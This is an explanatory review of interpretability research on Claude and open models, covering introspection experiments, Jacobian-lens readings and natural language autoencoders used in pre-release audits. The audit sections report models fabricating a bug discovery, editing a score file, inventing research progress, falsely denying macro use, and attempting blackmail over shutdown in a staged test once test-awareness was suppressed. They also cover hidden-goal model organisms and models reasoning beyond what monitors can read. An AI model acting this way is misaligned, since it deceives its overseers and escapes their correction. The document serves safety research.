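In later work on Claude, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* found a small part of the activations that largely determines which concept the model names. In one test, the researchers injected no concept but began the model's answer with a claim that it had detected a thought. The most likely next word was "elephant", which also ranked high in the Jacobian lens at a comma in the user's message. The model seemed to answer by looking back at what its J-space contained while it read the question.

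In one test, researchers added one J-lens vector, such as the vector for "lightning", at every token of the user's message. The model named that concept in most trials, but only where the response called for a name. The injection therefore made the concept available to report without making the model say it everywhere.

They then built concept vectors by Lindsey's method and split each into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part typically explained only 6 to 7% of the vector's variance, yet it produced reports nearly as often as pure J-lens vectors did, while the remainder produced few. The researchers had scaled both parts to the same length, which made the J-space part about four times its natural length. This scaling can't explain the difference, because the remainder still produced few reports at several times the strength. When they held the relevant J-space amounts at their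 normal values, the remainder had almost no effect.

The lens selects directions that lead to words, so an advantage at naming concepts is not surprising. A further test removed attention heads, since anything injected in the user's message can reach the response only through attention. An earlier experiment had identified the 1% of middle-layer heads that best relay J-lens vectors between positions. Most of these heads are in the first half of the middle block. Removing the relay heads cut the rate of correct reports from 0.54 to 0.09, while removing random heads from the same layers did not lower it. The relay heads hardly affect ordinary next-word predictions, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the drop.

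The rate of 0.54 is not directly comparable with Lindsey's 20% because the two experiments injected at different positions, and Gurnee and colleagues mainly measured which concept the model named, not whether it detected an injection unprompted. Their results show how a concept gets from the prompt to the report, but not how the model determines that it has something to report.

The J-space also influences how Claude describes its experience. When Sonnet 4.5 narrated its stream of consciousness, "thinking" was among the lens's top ten words at 58% of the positions and layers examined, and "feeling" at 17%. Removing the ten strongest J-lens vectors at 38 to 54% depth left the narration fluent but made it mechanical, while other edits of the same size changed little. Removing only the relay heads produced about a third of this effect. But removing the J-lens vectors had a similar effect on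 descriptions of another person's feelings, such as those of someone waiting by the phone for bad news. The J-space therefore seems to support language about experience in general rather than a separate record of the model's own experience.

### Noticing that something is wrong without knowing what

In the 20% of trials that Lindsey counted as successes, the model both detected the injection and named the concept, and these two abilities may have different causes. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on a Qwen and a Llama model with 821 concepts. They ran about 88,000 injection trials across different layers and strengths. The models could detect that something had happened but tended to guess what it was, with words such as "apple". The Qwen model detected weaker injections than the Llama model and stayed coherent more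 often.

Claude also has default guesses. A variant of Opus 4 trained to avoid refusals most often named "apple" and "elephant" in its false alarms. When Lindsey injected random vectors into Opus 4.1, at a size equivalent to strength 8, it claimed to detect something in 9 of 100 trials, and the words it named followed no clear pattern. Default guesses can't explain how Claude identifies "constellations", so the concept itself must influence the answer.

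That influence could produce a correct report without the model representing "a thought about constellations". One mechanism could detect unusual activations and trigger a "yes". The injected vector would then make "constellations" the most likely word when the model has to name something, just as it would in an ordinary sentence.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) supports this division in open models. Soon after the injected layer, features that the paper calls evidence carriers respond to changes in many different directions, and they respond more strongly to larger changes. They suppress gate features, found in later layers, that normally make the model deny detecting anything. For example, the gate features might raise the logit of "no" to 4 while "yes" is at 2. If the evidence carriers reduce the gate features' contribution by 3, "no" falls to 1 and the model answers "yes".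 Naming the injected concept depends on largely separate mechanisms in later layers.

This is a kind of self-monitoring, because the model responds to a change in its own activations, but it may be detecting little more than how unusual they are. The circuit is absent from models without post-training, which fits Lindsey's results. Removing the model's tendency to refuse requests does not remove the circuit, so the default "no" is not just a refusal.

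Training experiments also suggest that these skills are separate. Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman, in *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, trained a small open model to detect injections with 100% accuracy and identify the injected concept with 84% accuracy. Training on detection alone did little to improve identification, and neither kind of training much improved the model's control over its own representations. A model can therefore score perfectly on the detection test without gaining a general understanding of its internal states.

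### Does an injection simply make models say yes?

If a model is nearly certain to answer "no", almost any disturbance that flattens its output distribution will make "yes" more likely. With logits of 5 for "no" and 0 for "yes", the probability of "yes" is 0.7%. A disturbance that halves both logits raises this probability to 7.6% without the model detecting anything.

*Introspection or entropy?* tests whether injecting a concept also makes a model more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated factual questions, and concludes that current open models don't pass its tests for introspection. Another set of experiments, on Llama 3.1 8B, found that a general shift towards "yes" explained all of the model's apparent detection of injections. However, the same model could identify which of ten sentences had received an injection with up to 88% accuracy, where chance is 10%, and which of two injections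 was stronger with 83% accuracy. A bias towards "yes" can't explain those results, so even a small model can use information about changes to its activations, although the usual yes-or-no question is a poor way to test for this.

A low false-alarm rate alone doesn't answer the objection, because trials without injection can't reveal a bias that injection itself causes. Lindsey's unrelated questions are a better reply, at least for Opus 4.1. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* offers another, with evidence that detection in its models doesn't result only from some vectors pointing towards affirmative answers. If the gate affects only questions about the model's own state, an injection could also change the answers to those questions without changing others.

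A model may detect an injection more strongly than its output shows. *Latent Introspection* (2026) studied a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that almost always denied detecting an injection, although the injection slightly raised the logit of "yes". The detection signal was stronger inside the model, peaking at about 94 to 97% depth and weakening in the last few layers. When the prompt explained how introspection in a language model might work, the detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%.

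According to a summary of the work, *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, vague, poetic or mechanistically wrong explanations about resonance and echoes had similar effects to a correct one. The prompts may therefore work by increasing the model's general tendency to say "yes" rather than by directing it to relevant evidence. The signal could still be real, since this tendency could let evidence the model would otherwise ignore affect its answer, but the 39.9% is hard to interpret as a measure of self-knowledge.

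An attempt to repeat Lindsey's experiment on Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open models of its generation, had no successes in 400 injection trials and no false alarms in 80 controls. The main tests injected concepts at 67% of the model's depth, close to the best layer in Opus 4.1, and tests at 56, 71 and 79% also failed. Weaker injections did not affect the response, stronger ones made the model repeat the concept in nonsensical text, and no strength in between produced a coherent report of the injection.

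This is good evidence against the idea that size and post-training are enough. It is weaker evidence about Llama itself, since the experiment covered only two concepts, "love" and "all caps", and used a compressed version of the model's weights. The model also had to name the concept correctly, not just detect it, so the result doesn't contradict studies that found detection alone in other open models.

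*LLM Introspection* (Shiller, December 4, 2026), the broadest review so far, is also skeptical. It reproduced existing experiments on many models and tested how much of the results other explanations could account for. It also examined how detection relates to models' tendency to deny having mental states, which could hide a real ability. Shiller calls the overall results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors explain much of what looks like introspection. The most plausible candidates for a real ability are the leading companies' own models, but outsiders can't edit their activations. Shiller therefore thinks that researchers with access have to show that these models differ from open ones.

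The controls on Opus 4.1 address the simplest form of the objection that the model is biased towards answering yes, and the relay-head experiment shows that reports depend on a specific part of Claude. Neither tests whether Claude represents a thought as its own. For open models, the evidence that they are somewhat sensitive to internal disturbances is stronger than the evidence that they can identify what those disturbances contain.

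### Reacting to its own answers

One of Lindsey's experiments tests whether models can check their own behavior, which may be more useful to them than the artificial task of noticing an injection. Lindsey wrote an out-of-place answer such as "bread" on the model's behalf, then asked whether it had meant to say that. Opus 4.1 normally called the word an accident, but when Lindsey injected the "bread" vector into the activations before that answer, the model more often accepted it as intentional. The model therefore seems to check what it was representing earlier, not only whether the word fits the text. This effect was strongest at an earlier layer than the detection of injected thoughts, so the two probably use different mechanisms.

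Gurnee and colleagues looked for reactions that don't appear in the model's output. They compared Sonnet 4.5 with the base model it was post-trained from. The two often give similar answers, but the post-trained model represents the assistant's reaction earlier, while still processing the user's message. In one example, a user mentioned in passing that they had taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose. At 58% depth, the lens showed "unsafe" and "dangerous" in the post-trained model but only words such as "pain" and "feels" in the base model. With a normal dose, the post-trained model's readout contained "safe" instead.

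This reaction is about the user, but three other experiments looked for reactions to the model's own conduct. In the first, Sonnet 4.5 played one of 40 characters, such as a poet or a demon, or continued a conversation in which the assistant had drifted out of character. At the token that opens the assistant's turn, "disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked high in the lens. They didn't when the model played its usual role, and they never did in the base model. "Disclaimer" appeared in none of the conversations, so the lens wasn't repeating the text. Gurnee and colleagues interpret the words as a sign that the model represents the coming response as a departure from its usual behavior. But "fictional" could also describe the scene, which wouldn't require the model to represent itself.

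In the second experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes with no agreed right answer, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food. They then started its response with the option it had rejected. Right after that option, "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens output. This signal was much weaker in the base model. It was also much weaker when the forced answer was the preferred option, a factual error, or a choice that was wrong for some other person. Words such as "false" and "despite" also appeared, but in both models they were common after the errors too.

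Despite the "BUT", the model defended the rejected option in 88% of cases and ended its turn in another 11%. In the one remaining case, it backtracked, but only to deny having preferences. It defended the factual errors and the other person's wrong choices only 3% of the time. The conflict the lens showed therefore had little visible effect on the response. The researchers didn't remove or inject "BUT" to test whether it had any effect, so this is weaker evidence than Lindsey's "bread" experiment, where an edit changed the model's judgment of its own answer.

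In the third experiment, the base and post-trained models were instructed not to think about a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while copying an unrelated sentence. Both copied the sentence perfectly, but the forbidden concept appeared in the lens in nearly every trial. Across 40 concepts, words beginning with "fail" also appeared in 93% of trials in the post-trained model and 17% in the base model, and "damn" appeared in 82% and 30%. When the models were instructed to think about the concept, neither kind of word appeared in either model.

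Gurnee and colleagues tentatively call the failure words, such as "damn", a trace of metacognition, which would mean that the model noticed its failure. But they did not show that failing to suppress the concept caused these words to appear. The instruction alone might have, because telling someone not to think of something already suggests that they will fail. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, since suppression failed almost every time and left hardly any successes for comparison. In another of their tests, telling the model to "ignore" a concept kept it out of the lens more often. If failure words appeared in that test only when the concept did, that would be better evidence that the model monitors its own thoughts. Removing the forbidden concept from the activations and checking whether "damn" disappears with it would be an even more direct test.

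## Internal readings in audits of deployed models

Before releasing a model, AI companies audit it by putting it in difficult, often staged situations and looking for deception, sabotage or cheating. Auditors rely mainly on what the model writes and does. Anthropic has also read the middle layers of its production models, and in several audits it found relevant content there that was absent from what the models wrote.

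### Fabricated results and a false news story

Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens to cases from Anthropic's audits. In an internal coding session, Claude Opus 4.6 had to find a bug in a kernel, the core of an operating system, and failed. It then decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. At the word "add", the lens showed "fake" before the model had written anything related to deception. "Fake" stayed prominent while the model wavered between going ahead and making another honest attempt.

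The lens also showed "panic" at the comma where the model changed course. The word may come from the subject of the task rather than indicate an emotion, since a "kernel panic" is a type of system crash, but this explanation fits "fake" less well.

In another case, Opus 4.6 had to improve a system's performance score and instead edited the file containing the score. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values. An auditor could have found the misconduct by checking the file, but the reading adds some evidence that the model represented the edit as dishonest and wasn't making a mistake.

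Internal readings can also help explain why a model left something out. An auditing agent let Opus 4.5 choose what to search for, then returned invented results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and released unsafe models. The model left these results out of its answer and reported made-up research progress instead. In the middle of the results, the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", so the model had apparently recognized a prompt injection, which is text planted to manipulate a model, rather than overlooked the results. When the user asked whether it had seen them, the lens showed "honest" and "disclosure".

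Gurnee and colleagues selected these examples, so the examples don't show how often the lens misses misconduct, or how often "fake" appears when a model is behaving well. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda expects many false positives and some misses, and sees the lens mainly as a way to generate hypotheses. Nanda would not be surprised if it didn't help in a given investigation, but adds that hardly any existing technique can be relied on to help in every investigation.

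### A staged blackmail test

In a test that Anthropic has used on several models, the model manages a company's email and learns that an executive who plans to shut the model down that day is having an affair. As Sonnet 4.5 read the messages about the affair, the lens showed "leverage" and "scandal". At the shutdown announcement, the lens showed "survival" and "threat", and just before the model responded, it showed "leverage", "threatening" and even "murder". The model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. The words may show that the model had recognized the opportunity for blackmail, but they predicted its behavior poorly.

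"Fake" and "fictional" also appeared in the readings early in the prompt. To find out whether recognizing the test affected the model's behavior, Gurnee and colleagues collected 28 tokens related to artificial situations, such as "scenario", "simulation" and "mock". They removed the J-lens vectors of these tokens from the middle layers at every position, then ran six versions of the test 30 times each.

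| | Unedited model | Test-related vectors removed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning stated that the situation was a test | 71% | 3% |
| Model attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 (7%) |

The drop in the first row is partly a result of the method, because removing a word's J-lens vector makes that word harder to produce, whatever the model has recognized. The second row is better evidence, because none of the removed tokens concerns blackmail or ethics. However, the researchers chose the tokens from readouts on the same six prompts, and the table compares the edited model only with the unedited one, so removing 28 other directions might also have led to some blackmail. Nanda adds that removing a J-lens vector deletes only part of a concept, so some suspicion may have remained in the edited model.

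An earlier audit supports the result. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests, but that the misalignment rate rose to about 8% when researchers subtracted a vector for recognizing tests. In both experiments, recognizing the test was only part of the reason for good behavior. The model still refused in most of the edited blackmail runs, often reasoning that blackmail is wrong regardless of its situation.

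### Describing an activation in sentences

The Jacobian lens produces an unordered list of single tokens. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a method that produces whole paragraphs. The method uses two modified copies of the model under study.

1. Record the residual stream h at one token and one layer, usually two-thirds of the way through the model.
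2. Give h to the first copy, the verbalizer, by inserting it into a fixed prompt in place of a token's input vector. The verbalizer writes a description of fewer than 500 tokens.
3. Give only this description to the second copy, the reconstructor, which contains the model's layers up to the chosen one. A learned linear map and a constant turn its output into a vector ĥ.
4. Measure the squared distance |h − ĥ|². Train the reconstructor to reduce it, and use reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a small distance.

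The copies first train on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text before the token. Without this step, the verbalizer produces nonsense, because it has never received a middle-layer activation as input.

The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing h̄ gives an average squared error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The summaries alone brought the FVE to 0.3–0.4, and full training brought it to 0.6–0.8. The 20–40% of the variance left unexplained could still matter, because a component with a small share of the variance can have most of the effect, as in the two-step questions.

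Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, a summary for general readers, calls an explanation good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. An explanation could meet that standard without being true or even readable, for example if the two copies developed a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by shuffling the points in the descriptions, paraphrasing them and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

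### What the audit of Opus 4.6 found

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, a user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The same early signs appeared in four other transcripts, each with a different language.

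This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. They later found such examples in the data. This is the most convincing of the audit cases because the researchers could confirm the suspected cause in the training data, without relying on the descriptions.

In another case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on that result. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave the answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive. A separate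 analysis of how features influenced the answer also found the precomputed result.

Gurnee and colleagues describe what seems to be the same behavior in Opus 4.6, where the lens showed "hiding" at the start of the tool call and "secret" after the wrong output. They note that the system prompt had described the tool calls as private, which would explain "hiding". Without that context, the two words suggest a plan to deceive, so a list of words alone can point to a motive that a fuller investigation doesn't support.

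The audit of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, found signs of a motive that the model hadn't stated. The model was told not to use macros in a task, but it used one anyway and added a line to its script claiming that it hadn't. The descriptions referred to a grader that this line might mislead, though the model had written nothing about a grader.

To test whether such descriptions capture something the model uses, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while the system prompt indicated a reward for even ones. The model almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of an activation in the system prompt, and used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited descriptions into vectors. Adding the difference between the two vectors to the model's activations at that one token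 made odd answers much more common, and did so more effectively than adding a random vector. The edit didn't mention any particular number, so it probably changed how the model represented the reward.

### Checking for invented detail

The descriptions often contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one named a specific chronicle that the text didn't mention. To study such errors, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extract claims about the input text from the descriptions and compare them with the text. They found three patterns:

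- Claims about the general theme were more often true than claims about names or quotations.
- Claims that also appeared in the descriptions of nearby tokens were more often true.
- Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, though the difference was too noisy to settle individual cases.

The researchers therefore look for recurring themes and use other methods to check important findings. Their error analysis covers only claims about the input, which anyone can compare with the text. A claim that the model suspects a trick can't be checked this way, and may be more or less reliable than claims about the input. False claims stayed about equally common throughout training, so a better reconstruction doesn't mean a more truthful description.

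### Recognizing tests without saying so

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also measured how often Opus 4.6 seemed to recognize a test without mentioning it. They took descriptions at 50 random tokens of each response and counted the response as aware if another model classified any of the descriptions as referring to a test. They used 50 transcripts of ordinary coding sessions as a control and counted two as aware, both of which were conversations about designing tests.

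The rate exceeded 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of these ten, the model never said that it was being tested, so someone reading the transcripts would have missed the signal. But 5% is a low threshold, because with only 50 control transcripts, the true rate in ordinary use could be above 10%. Some of the evaluations were also standard exams, and a model can recognize the format of an exam question without suspecting a safety test.

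Better evidence comes from changing how likely the model was to suspect a test. The measured rate rose when researchers added a vector for recognizing tests and fell when they subtracted it. When they rewrote prompts from 11 evaluations to sound more like real requests, the rate fell or stayed the same in all 11, though several differences were within the noise. The measure therefore seems to track the model's suspicion, but a rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model assigns a 20% probability to being tested.

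On the blackmail test, reading the transcript revealed the model's suspicion more often than reading the descriptions did, partly because the descriptions covered only 50 tokens of a response thousands of tokens long. Even descriptions of tokens right next to a stated suspicion did not mention it.

Auditors can also ask the model afterwards whether the transcript came from a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues object that the model could then work out something it hadn't recognized at the time, or answer dishonestly. They argue that a verbalizer has less opportunity to make new inferences because it receives only one activation.

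### Models with a known fault

Researchers can test these methods more rigorously on models in which they have deliberately created a fault. One test used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden goal of exploiting errors in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Its training data included an invented Oxford study that listed 52 of these errors, including a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of them and to conceal that it was doing so.

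An AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then had to find the underlying cause. It could do so without access to the training data, using only a natural language autoencoder and conversations with the target. The autoencoder also helped agents that could search all the training data. A sparse autoencoder trained on the same general texts didn't reliably help, because it showed individual biases but not the idea that connected them.

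The comparison has limits. Agents that could search only the pretraining data often found the invented study almost immediately, and the autoencoder didn't help them. The autoencoder also didn't significantly increase the number of biases found. The researchers had extended the grading rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals. The verbalizer also started as a copy of the target and had the same knowledge of the invented study, so its descriptions could include things it remembered as well as what was in the activation.

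The result also depended on depth. The successful autoencoder used a layer just before the midpoint of the model. The output of one that used a layer two-thirds of the way through often mentioned particular biases but never reward models. In this model, the general explanation was evidently easier to read in the middle layers, while the specific behaviors it led to were still readable in later ones.

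Gurnee and colleagues tested the Jacobian lens on a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. They gave it 40 ordinary coding requests, such as one for code to validate credit card numbers, and started its response with "I". In the middle layers, words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" ranked among the lens's top ten far more often than in a normal version of the model, where they almost never did.

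However, the words were already common in an earlier version of the model, which had been trained on documents about cheating but had not yet learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. They could therefore reflect knowledge of the documents as much as an intention to deceive. The researchers also chose in advance which words to count, and this works only when they know what kind of fault to expect.

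### Reasoning that models don't write down

Companies commonly have one AI model monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning, as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties this monitoring relies on are weakening, some faster than expected.

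One reason is that models can now solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. According to a Chinese news report on the AISI study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved math problems without written steps that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes a similar change in Claude Mythos 5.2 and notes that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey gives this as a reason for Anthropic's interpretability team to focus more on methods that directly inspect activations, where any reasoning that a model doesn't write down must still take place.

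For now, transcripts remain very useful. Rein (2026) points out in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that recent incidents, including some in which AI systems hacked other companies, left plenty of evidence in written reasoning and logs.

Auditors who read a model's middle layers may still miss things that don't appear in the transcript. Gurnee and colleagues caution that a form of misbehavior might become so well practiced that a model can carry it out without using the J-space, just as Sonnet 4.5 can place a line break without it.
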